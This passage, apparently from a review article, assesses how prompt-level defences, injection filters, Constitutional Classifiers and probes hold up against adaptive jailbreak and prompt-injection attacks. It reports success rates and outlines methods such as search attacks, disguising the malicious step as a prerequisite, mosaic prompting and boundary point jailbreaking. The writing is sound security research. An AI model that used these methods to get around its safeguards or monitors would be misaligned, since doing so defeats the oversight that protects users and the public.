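The team tested spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles email, chat and travel bookings while an attacker injects text to make it do something else. A fixed attack template succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% against both defences. People found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

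The filters did slightly better. When they protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack succeeded about 90% of the time or more against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

Defenses that test incoming text for hostile instructions didn't help much either. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. The reinforcement-learning attack evaded it in every case and still made the main model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the outside text probably caused it. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about how MELON worked. The success rate rose to 95% when the attacker had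 MELON's paper and code, because the search found text that gave different instructions depending on which task the agent had.

Attacks also defeated the defences that train the model. They succeeded on every request against Circuit Breakers, in every case tried against StruQ, and 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

People were better at this than the search program, though it is hard to say by how much. Of 29 scenarios that both attempted, the program succeeded on 69%, while at least one person succeeded on each. But that compares one run of the program with up to several hundred people. Only three individuals attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

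Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the scenarios, their attacks would have been guaranteed to fail against these defences, because injected text can't change a plan that already exists. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the results therefore don't show that every control built into a system's architecture fails. Agents that plan this way can do fewer kinds of task, so they aren't a general solution.

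### Why the defences failed

The protective prompts failed because instructions and attacks both reach the model as text. Hines and colleagues compare this to the early telephone network, which carried its control tones on the same line as people's voices. Hackers known as phone phreaks imitated the tones to get free long-distance calls. Phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, but today's language models don't have one, so an attacker can write text that competes with the protective prompt.

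Sandwiching makes the user's task more prominent, on the theory that attacks work by distracting the model from it. But many of the successful injections presented the malicious step as a prerequisite for that task. Reminding the agent of its task does not help against these injections and might even make the false prerequisite seem more urgent.

The filters have a different weakness, which comes from their training. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers that their makers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. (Google doesn't publish how Model Armor works.) Such a classifier learns to recognize attacks like those in its training data, and an attacker who can keep trying will eventually produce one that looks different.

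A malicious instruction often looks like ordinary office administration. The same request to transfer fifty dollars is fine if it comes from the account holder but an attack if it comes from a web page. A filter that checks the wording without the context has to either let such requests through or block a lot of legitimate email.

This problem is less severe for jailbreaks, because a request for a nerve agent is alarming no matter who sends it. But a jailbreaker can invent a context, such as a novel or research, and the filter has to distinguish invented contexts from real ones. Fiction was one of the disguises that worked against RPO.

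### Which models and which attacks

These experiments don't show that prompt-level security is worthless on every model.

Nasr and colleagues tested seven prompt-level defences, but they tested only RPO against jailbreaks and the other six against prompt injections. Their results therefore include one direct test of jailbreaking through a protective prompt and none of jailbreaking through an input filter. They don't name the model behind RPO. The gradient attack needs the model's weights, and the reinforcement-learning attack got part of its score from the probability the model gave to a harmful answer. An outsider who sees only text replies couldn't run either attack in that form. The 98% attack success rate is strong evidence that RPO doesn't make a model safe, but we can infer little from it about how often an ordinary user could jailbreak ChatGPT or Claude.

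Two tests of RPO also disagree. Zhou and colleagues ran a gradient attack for 500 steps against Vicuna with RPO in place, and it succeeded 1% of the time. Nasr and colleagues ran the same type of attack, and it succeeded 96% of the time. The tests used different requests and possibly different models, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from better tuning.

The results for the other prompt-level defences vary considerably by model. The table gives the share of AgentDojo scenarios in which the injection worked, first with a fixed template and then with the search attack. It lists MetaSecAlign as a model because MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections.

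| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
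| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |

The much-quoted rise in attack success from 1% to above 95% comes from the spotlighting row, in the MetaSecAlign column. That 1% is mostly due to the model's training, since the fixed template worked only 5% of the time even without spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting barely stopped the template, and PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly stopped it either. So in these cases the defenses offered little protection for the dynamic attack to remove.

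GPT-5 Mini is the exception. It resisted the template completely with no defence, and the search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence but 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that protective prompts add no robustness, which fairly describes the other three models but not clearly this one. However, the difference may be due to chance, because they ran the search only once per scenario and results vary a lot from run to run.

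The human contest doesn't confirm the benefit either, because fewer than 1% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded in the one spotlighting scenario, with or without the defence.

PIGuard reduced the search attack's success on every model, by between a quarter and two fifths, but it also interfered with legitimate work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with no defence and 39% with PIGuard. PIGuard may look robust partly because it blocks so much, and nobody knows how well it would resist attacks if its makers tuned it to an acceptable rate of false positives.

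The attackers also had advantages that real ones may lack. The search attack received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, whereas a commercial service would normally reveal at most that it had blocked something. The attack could also read the agent's output. A jailbreaker can do that too, but someone who plants text on a web page doesn't see how a stranger's assistant responds, and would have to test the attack on their own account.

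When the search succeeded, it usually needed far fewer than the 800 queries it was allowed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries to the first success was 13 with no defence and 14 with spotlighting. On GPT-5 Mini, the medians were 58 and about 74. No combination in the table had a median above 93. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty somewhat. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be beaten at all, not how much computation that would take, so they deliberately assumed plenty of computing power.

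### Later tests

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, ran something close to the missing experiment, with jailbreaks instead of injections and an attacker who sees only text and a verdict on each attempt. They took 300 HarmBench requests and gave a small attacking model ten tries at each. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

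| Defence | One fixed prompt | Up to ten adaptive tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% |

The layered defence combines spotlighting and a reminder with a check in which the model rereads its own answer, so it isn't purely prompt-level. Every defence let through far more requests when the attacker could retry, but each still gave some protection. Spotlighting stopped the model from answering roughly one in four of the requests it would have answered undefended, which is useful but far from secure. A stronger attacker with more tries might well eliminate this benefit.

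They then hid the model's replies from the attacker and told it only that each try had failed. On a sample of 100 requests, the attacker still succeeded on 70 with no defence and 41 with the layered defence, close to the rates in the table. Most of its gain therefore came from having ten tries rather than from reading the replies. This helps explain the jump in the AgentDojo results, because that comparison also set a single template against hundreds of varied attempts. However, the attacker here was a model with only 7 billion parameters, and a more capable one could probably learn more from the replies.

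Ten tries also helped the attacker less than they would have if each try had an independent 34% chance of success. In that case, at least one of the ten would succeed 98% of the time, not 74%. This is probably because some requests are much harder than others, and extra tries don't help with requests that never work.

To save effort, Bayoumi and colleagues first applied the protective measures only to prompts that a filter judged risky. The filter passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, so they dropped the filter and protected every prompt. However, on 250 harmless questions that only sound dangerous, the self-reminder raised wrongful refusals by Llama 3.1 8B from 8% to 23%. Xie and colleagues had found almost no side effects in 2023, but they tested tasks such as translation and summarising, where a model has little reason to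 refuse.

Two other papers from 2026 tested system prompts against prompt injection, with different results. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) concerns models that explain the verdict of a solver, a program that checks logical formulas. The attacker injects text to make the model report the opposite verdict. A hardened system prompt, which told the model to trust the solver over everything else, cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 14%. An attack written with that prompt in mind raised the rate back to 43%, and it required only a good guess about the defence, not a search.

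*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its text-based defence stopped 94% of static attacks and weakened only modestly when another language model adapted its attacks to the defence. The successful attacks changed the task or the format, for example by getting a haiku instead of the requested answer. None got the system to authorise an action, because a mechanism outside the model controls authorisation. These results are weak evidence about jailbreaks, because attackers have much more to gain from obtaining ransomware than from changing an answer into a haiku.

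None of these experiments tested dynamic jailbreaks on a leading commercial model both with and without a protective prompt. The studies that used commercial models used fixed attack prompts. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) studied 82 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that a protective prompt optimised on one model often helps others that behave similarly. The researchers took their attacks from a collection of multi-turn conversations but sent only the last message of each, which removed any effect of the earlier turns. Their result is useful to a company that wants cheap protection against known attacks, but it does not show what happens when the attacker responds.

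Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, sent 3,312 single-message attacks to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were protected only by their built-in safeguards. About 23% succeeded outright. On a scale that gives partial credit for partly harmful answers, attacks that disguised suspicious words scored 13%, while attacks aimed at the checks on a model's answers scored 72% to 79%. That suggests the models detect forbidden words in a prompt much better than they detect harm in their own answers. But the researchers couldn't see which safeguard had acted. They inferred it from the safeguard they had designed each attack to avoid, and a model's refusal training could produce the same pattern without any input filter.

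## Tests of the classifiers that guard commercial models

Unlike outside testers, a developer can see which safeguard stopped an attack and can rerun the attack with a classifier switched off. Anthropic has published several tests of its own classifiers, and UK AISI has attacked classifiers from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's classifiers look for dangerous subjects, whereas the small detectors that Nasr and colleagues beat, such as PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector, look for signs of an attack whatever its purpose. Those detectors learned from collections of known attacks. Anthropic's classifiers are trained on a large number of examples that language models generate from written rules about a field such as chemical weapons. They also check the model's answers, not only the user's prompts, which helps because an attacker can disguise a question in many ways but still needs a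 usable answer.

However, each classifier covers only its own field. One trained on chemical weapons won't stop anyone from getting help with fraud, so the model still depends on its refusal training for most kinds of harm.

### Training on written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these filters. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden topics, written in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and common medications. Without the permitted topics, the classifier might learn to block anything that mentions a chemical.

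To produce the training data, the researchers used a "helpful-only" model, which has no refusal training. It wrote requests on every topic and then answered them. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of existing techniques and had it invent new attacks. They added a large pool of ordinary requests so that the classifiers would learn not to flag them.

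They trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Glukhov and colleagues had pointed out that a filter that sees only the answer can't recognise harmful content written in a code it doesn't know. The input classifier partly makes up for this because Sharma and colleagues trained it to block prompts that try to set up a code.

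A developer can also retrain a classifier on new attacks. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 in July 2026, and the classifier blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

### The first bounty

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by offering people up to $15,000 to break it. They ran the contest through HackerOne, which organises rewards for finding security flaws, and invited 405 of 800 applicants. About 183 actively took part. Participants had to find one method that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

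The participants had a description of the system and could change their prompts whenever it blocked them. For most of the contest, they could also revise a report once, after learning which of its answers had passed. The attacks were therefore dynamic, and the participants got more feedback than a real attacker would.

The researchers graded the answers against checklists of technical details, which they drew from the answers a model without safeguards gave to the same questions. A jailbroken answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average.

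The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the test (90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports. None had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had passing answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports.

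One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed completely, but only because a fault in the deployment let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably don't count this as a failure of the classifier, but an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system was at fault.

The questions also varied a lot in difficulty. More than 30 reports contained a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. Someone who wanted a single piece of information might therefore have found the system fairly weak or very strong, depending on the question.

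The best reports mostly relied on rewording a question until it sounded innocent, or on getting very long answers that earned points for their length. Sharma and colleagues argue that these methods exploited the grading more than the classifiers, and that many of the answers were less useful than their scores suggest. This is plausible for the long answers, but rewording a harmful request is an ordinary way to jailbreak a model, and it has worked if the answer is still useful.

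They also argue that partial success doesn't help an attacker much with a long project. Suppose a weapon takes ten steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, which matches the best participant's record. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes the steps are equally hard and independent. It also ignores whatever the attacker already knows or can look up, so the real chance could be much higher.

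The bounty's biggest problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, which is too much for a commercial chatbot. Stopping jailbreaks is much easier for a filter that blocks almost half of all traffic than for one that has to let ordinary chemistry questions through, so the bounty mainly shows that strong protection is possible if usefulness doesn't matter.

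### With the classifiers on and off

Sharma and colleagues also ran the comparison that outsiders can't. They took a random 10% of the prompts from the bounty and sent them to the model with different safeguards in place. The rates are per prompt:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

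Refusal training stopped almost none of these attacks, and the input classifier stopped about six out of seven of the rest. This is good evidence that a prompt-level filter can add a lot of protection to a commercial model.

This result probably overstates what an input classifier could do alone, because the participants wrote their prompts against the full system and the researchers replayed them unchanged. Someone who faced only the input classifier would have concentrated on beating it. The 16% baseline is also oddly low for a model with no safeguards, apparently because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the filters that the answers were often no longer harmful. Even 0.5% isn't negligible for an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts.

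The researchers then built a usable version by adding more permitted topics, adjusting the thresholds, and training smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to cover only chemical weapons. On a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, this version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

This version cut the success rate of 5,681 attacks from 86% to under 5%. The attacks were of kinds that the classifiers hadn't seen in training, but software generated them by combining known techniques, and nobody revised them when they failed. The researchers therefore tested this usable version only with static attacks, unlike the unusable version, which withstood dynamic attackers.

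### Judging the prompt and the answer together

A year later, Anthropic replaced the two-classifier design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that red-teamers had found two kinds of attack that got past the old design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through a longer harmless text, and the model puts them back together. In an obfuscation attack, the model answers in disguised language that looks innocent without the prompt. Each classifier checked only half of the exchange, and an attacker could make each half look harmless.

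The new "exchange classifier" checks the prompt, then keeps checking the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. A riddle about flavourings might look fine by itself but suspicious next to a prompt that asks the model to describe one thing in terms of another.

Disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions where guessing gets about 25%. Cunningham and colleagues found that it scored 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. A jailbreak that leaves the model barely better than guessing isn't much use to someone building a weapon. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability even less.

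The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair. To reduce this, the researchers first put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it, which checked every exchange and passed on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic. This classifier can flag exchanges more readily because a false alarm leads only to a second check.

They then replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations. The model already computes those activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with around 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe also makes different mistakes from a separate classifier, and the two together did better than either alone. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and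 sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines their scores.

Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to try to get each system to answer eight questions about weapons. An answer again passed if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to more than five questions, and a universal jailbreak if it got passing answers to all eight.

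| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Cost relative to the old pair | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

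The savings are very large, and the final system refuses only about one real query in 2,000. It is therefore a much more convincing defence than the prototype, which refused 44%.

The improvement in security is harder to judge because the numbers are small. At the old pair's rate, red-teamers would have found about four high-risk vulnerabilities each in the exchange classifier and the final system. They found two and one respectively, and either result could be luck. Across all three newer systems they found eight, compared with 19 expected at the old rate, which looks more like a real improvement. But the systems guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards along the way.

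The zeros in the table also depend on a strict definition of a universal jailbreak. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find and yielded at least six of the eight answers. It would count as a universal jailbreak if the term meant a method that works on most requests in a domain. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Presumably similar experts would have a decent chance of finding one for the final system, which faced about 1,700 hours of testing in its bounty.

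These results give only limited support to filtering prompts. Anthropic gave up its separate input classifier because attackers could get around it. The exchange classifier also checks the answer, and the probe uses the model's internal state, so only part of the newer defence acts on the prompt.

### Boundary point jailbreaking

People carried out the attacks in Anthropic's bounties, sometimes with help from other models. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, is an automated attack, and the only feedback it needs is whether the system blocked each input. UK AISI ran it against GPT-5's input classifier and Constitutional Classifiers. By UK AISI's count, only one attack had fully succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers in over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming.

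It beat both. The scores below are averages on questions about biological misuse that the attack had not practised on:

| Target | Average score | Best of 50 tries per question | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% | 660,000 | about $330 |
| Constitutional Classifiers, with further prompting | 68% | 80.4% | as above | as above |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 75.6% | 94.3% | 800,000 | about $210 |

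The score on Constitutional Classifiers was 0% before the attack. The costs and query counts are for running the search. The further prompting used basic techniques to get fuller answers from the model.

A score is the share of specific technical details that an answer contains, so 25.5% doesn't mean that a quarter of the questions got full answers. Still, Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak and was the first fully automated attack it knew of to beat the classifiers with so little feedback. OpenAI knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human-written jailbreak.

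The GPT-5 result comes about as close as any experiment to showing that dynamic jailbreaks defeat prompt-level security. The attack was dynamic, it targeted an input filter on a leading commercial product, and the resulting method worked on new questions in a dangerous field.

But an ordinary attacker couldn't simply spend $210 and do the same, because UK AISI used accounts that OpenAI wouldn't ban. So many blocked prompts would probably have gotten a normal account banned long before the search finished. For comparison, 660,000 queries is nearly as many as all the red-teamers together sent to Anthropic's older system in Cunningham and colleagues' tests.

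The running cost also excludes the months UK AISI spent developing the attack. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. UK AISI has withheld the attack text and some of the details. It also notes that Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people with less time and fewer queries, and this result doesn't show that they fail at that.

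The attack beat only the classifiers, so UK AISI added a basic jailbreak that a person had found to get past the model's own refusals. It describes such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. This is consistent with the bounty prompts, where refusal training made little difference.

Both companies have since added measures against this attack and released newer models, so the scores describe earlier systems. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough, because the attack is a general search method that attackers can rerun against new classifiers. UK AISI therefore also wants developers to monitor traffic as a whole.

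In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues had already shown with an attack called STACK that layered pipelines can be beaten in stages.

### Fable 5 and its fallback model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the requests that the new safeguards flag, ITPro reported. This fallback can make a jailbreak less useful, because an attacker who gets help with hacking may have got it from Opus 4.8, which they could have used in the first place. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's tests of hacking ability because its classifiers fired so consistently.

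ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that an external bounty found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours, and that outside red-teaming organisations then failed to find one too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes cyber safeguards that follow the newer design, in which a probe checks all traffic and a separate classifier checks whatever the probe flags. Anthropic trained the classifier mostly on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it expects those to matter most for large-scale misuse.

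One internal test uses a dynamic attacker, a helpful-only model that can call the guarded model up to 400 times. The attacker can see when the classifiers have blocked it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. It must complete a real task in a sealed-off environment, such as building working ransomware, and software checks the result. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

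Outside testers had little success either. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to ask for 100 pieces of harmful information and 100 with both harmful and legitimate uses. It got useful answers to two of the 200 requests, both from the second group. In a separate test on 24 pieces of vulnerable code, its attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws, which Anthropic's policy allows, but never to produce a working exploit.

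Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits for publicly known flaws from Fable 5.1. It found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 possible breaks. One was just a request to find and fix a flaw. In the other ten, the testers split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without telling the model what the pieces were for. Glukhov and colleagues described this technique, called mosaic prompting, in 2023.

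Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one only after a second, weaker model had supplied the crucial parts. Anthropic doesn't regard these as serious failures, since its policy allows each request individually and it expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. If that expectation is wrong, the testers got valuable help from Fable 5.1 without triggering its filters.

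Anthropic concludes that jailbreaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". That seems about right for attackers with tens of hours, but 74 hours is very little next to the months UK AISI put into its attack. The safeguards also block some harmless work. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 blocks less of it than Fable 5 did at launch, but still more than Claude Opus 5, because the company chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

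Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. It also has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The results for 5.1 may not apply to it.

### Which model the attacks reached

Anthropic also recorded which model answered when an attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded. It did this only for prompt injections, so the figures provide little evidence about jailbreaks, but they show how a fallback can go wrong. The table leaves out Anthropic's extra defences against injection.

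| Test | All successful attacks | Through a fallback model | On Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks from public contests | 5 of 7,124 | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |
| Coding, automated attacker | 9.3% of attempts | 9.8% of requests | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.9% of attempts | all of them | 0 of 2,826 |
| Controlling a computer | 2 of 2,800 | 1 | 1 |
| Browsing the web | 29 of 1,100 | 21 | 8 |

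In the coding tests, every successful attack went through the fallback model. The cyber classifier flagged most of the requests and sent them to Opus 4.8, which was easier to hijack. A fallback makes sense against a jailbreaker, who gets a weaker tool, but less sense against a prompt injection, because the user is the victim and gets a more vulnerable assistant. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

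The zeros for Fable 5.1 in these tests are weaker evidence of its security than they appear, because the classifier decided which requests it would answer and may well have diverted the most dangerous ones. Gray Swan also trained the first coding attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it on Fable 5.1 without further training. In the browsing tests, eight attacks succeeded on Fable 5.1 directly. Anthropic's extra defences stopped all the browsing attacks and cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate to 12.8%, but that attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios.

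### Outside the high-risk fields

For most harmful requests, the model relies on its refusal training and any protection the system prompt adds. Anthropic tested these defenses on Fable 5.1 with its real-time classifiers switched off. The model responded harmlessly to single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages 94.7% of the time with no system prompt, and 99.5% of the time with Claude.ai's system prompt. The system prompt removed about nine in ten of the failures and raised wrongful refusals only from zero to 0.34%.

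Those requests were static, but Anthropic also had another Claude model play a user who tries to steer the conversation towards harm over several turns. In the child safety tests, the share of conversations that Fable 5.1 handled properly rose from 84% to 100% with the system prompt. In the election tests, it fell from 90% to 88%, well within the margin of error.

This comes close to the experiment missing from the laboratory studies, since it tests a protective prompt on a leading commercial model against a simulated user who applies pressure over a whole conversation. However, the pressure is fairly mild, because the simulated user follows a description of a persona and some tactics and doesn't search through hundreds of prompts for one that works. Anthropic encourages companies that use its API to add their own safety instructions.

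## Automated attack campaigns against commercial models

The simulated users in Anthropic's tests were fairly gentle. Outside researchers have pushed harder, using one language model to attack others automatically with requests for anything from insults to ransomware. They report success rates from 0.04% to 100%. Some models are much easier to jailbreak than others, but the rates also depend on what the researchers asked for, how long the attacker could keep trying, and who judged whether an answer was harmful.

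### Four attacks on three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* is a 2026 paper by Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco sent 7,826 harmful requests to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and, some months later, Fable 5.1. The attacker was an open-weight model without refusal behaviour, and it received only the target's text replies.

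The campaign used two dynamic attacks, which revise prompts using feedback, and two static attacks, which don't get any. In the first dynamic attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker writes several versions of a prompt, a scorer rates the replies, and the program drops the weak versions and branches out from the strong ones, here to a depth of three. The second is PAIR, the rewriting attack that Zhou and colleagues tested RPO against, which ran here for up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams. Of the static attacks, Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP) rewrites the request once, for instance by appealing to authority, and the other applies fixed templates that encode the request, split it up or wrap it in a role-play.

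A panel of five models from five companies then re-judged every apparent success. The table counts only answers that at least four of the five rated harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion (PAP) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

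In the first three rows, an attempt is one complete run of the method on one request, however many prompts it took. PAIR covered only some of the requests, partly because a bug stopped the Fable 5 run. In the last row, each request counts six times, once for each template, which makes the templates look slightly worse than they were. But even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 were on different requests, the templates would have worked on only 1% of requests, still far below the tree search's success rate.

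Some static attacks still work. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewrite did nearly as well as a full tree search. Likewise, *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that a static attack called JARC succeeded on up to 84% of 50 requests against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, while PAIR succeeded on 2%. Developers seem to have fixed the weakness to requests disguised by encoding, but giving a plausible reason for asking still works fairly often, and Franco points out that filters that look at the surface of a prompt will struggle to catch this.

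The persuasion rate rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1, but Franco also changed the attacker between the two rounds. Qwen3-32B attacked the first two models, and a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, attacked Fable 5.1. Franco doubts that this explains the gap, because a better attacker should have helped every method about equally and shouldn't have made Fable 5.1 look safer than Fable 5 on child safety, as happened under tree search. The first argument isn't very convincing. Persuasion gives the attacker one chance, so the quality of its writing probably matters more there than in a tree search, where the scorer weeds out bad prompts. Franco accepts that the size of the gap is uncertain and that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle it, but nobody has done that yet.

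The models also often returned nothing. Under tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 answered 91% of the time, Fable 5.1 answered 76% and Fable 5 only 56%. When the models answered, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 under tree search therefore came almost entirely from not answering. An empty reply is as useless as a refusal to an attacker who wants ransomware, so the lead is real, but it may not be due to the model's training.

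### One prompt or a whole conversation

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-prompt and conversational attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and about 466 conversational attacks, in which the attacker could change its approach after each reply. The attacker might adopt a role, reframe a refused request, split a task into parts, or start with something harmless and escalate.

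These are nine of the 15 results:

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

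Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally safe on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 did more than twice as badly in conversation. Conley and Chang conclude that a company shouldn't choose a model by its single-prompt score, which seems right.

It's less clear that the extra turns caused the increase. Rates for Amazon's three Nova models fell by 26 to 35 percentage points. That would be very strange if the two tests used the same requests, because an attacker in a conversation can always open with the best single prompt and stop if it works. The tests must therefore differ in something besides the number of turns. They may differ in subject matter, since the single prompts did best on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, whereas the conversations covered subjects such as murder, bomb threats and getting the model to reveal its instructions. Whatever the difference is, it could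 also explain part of GPT-5.4's ninefold rise.

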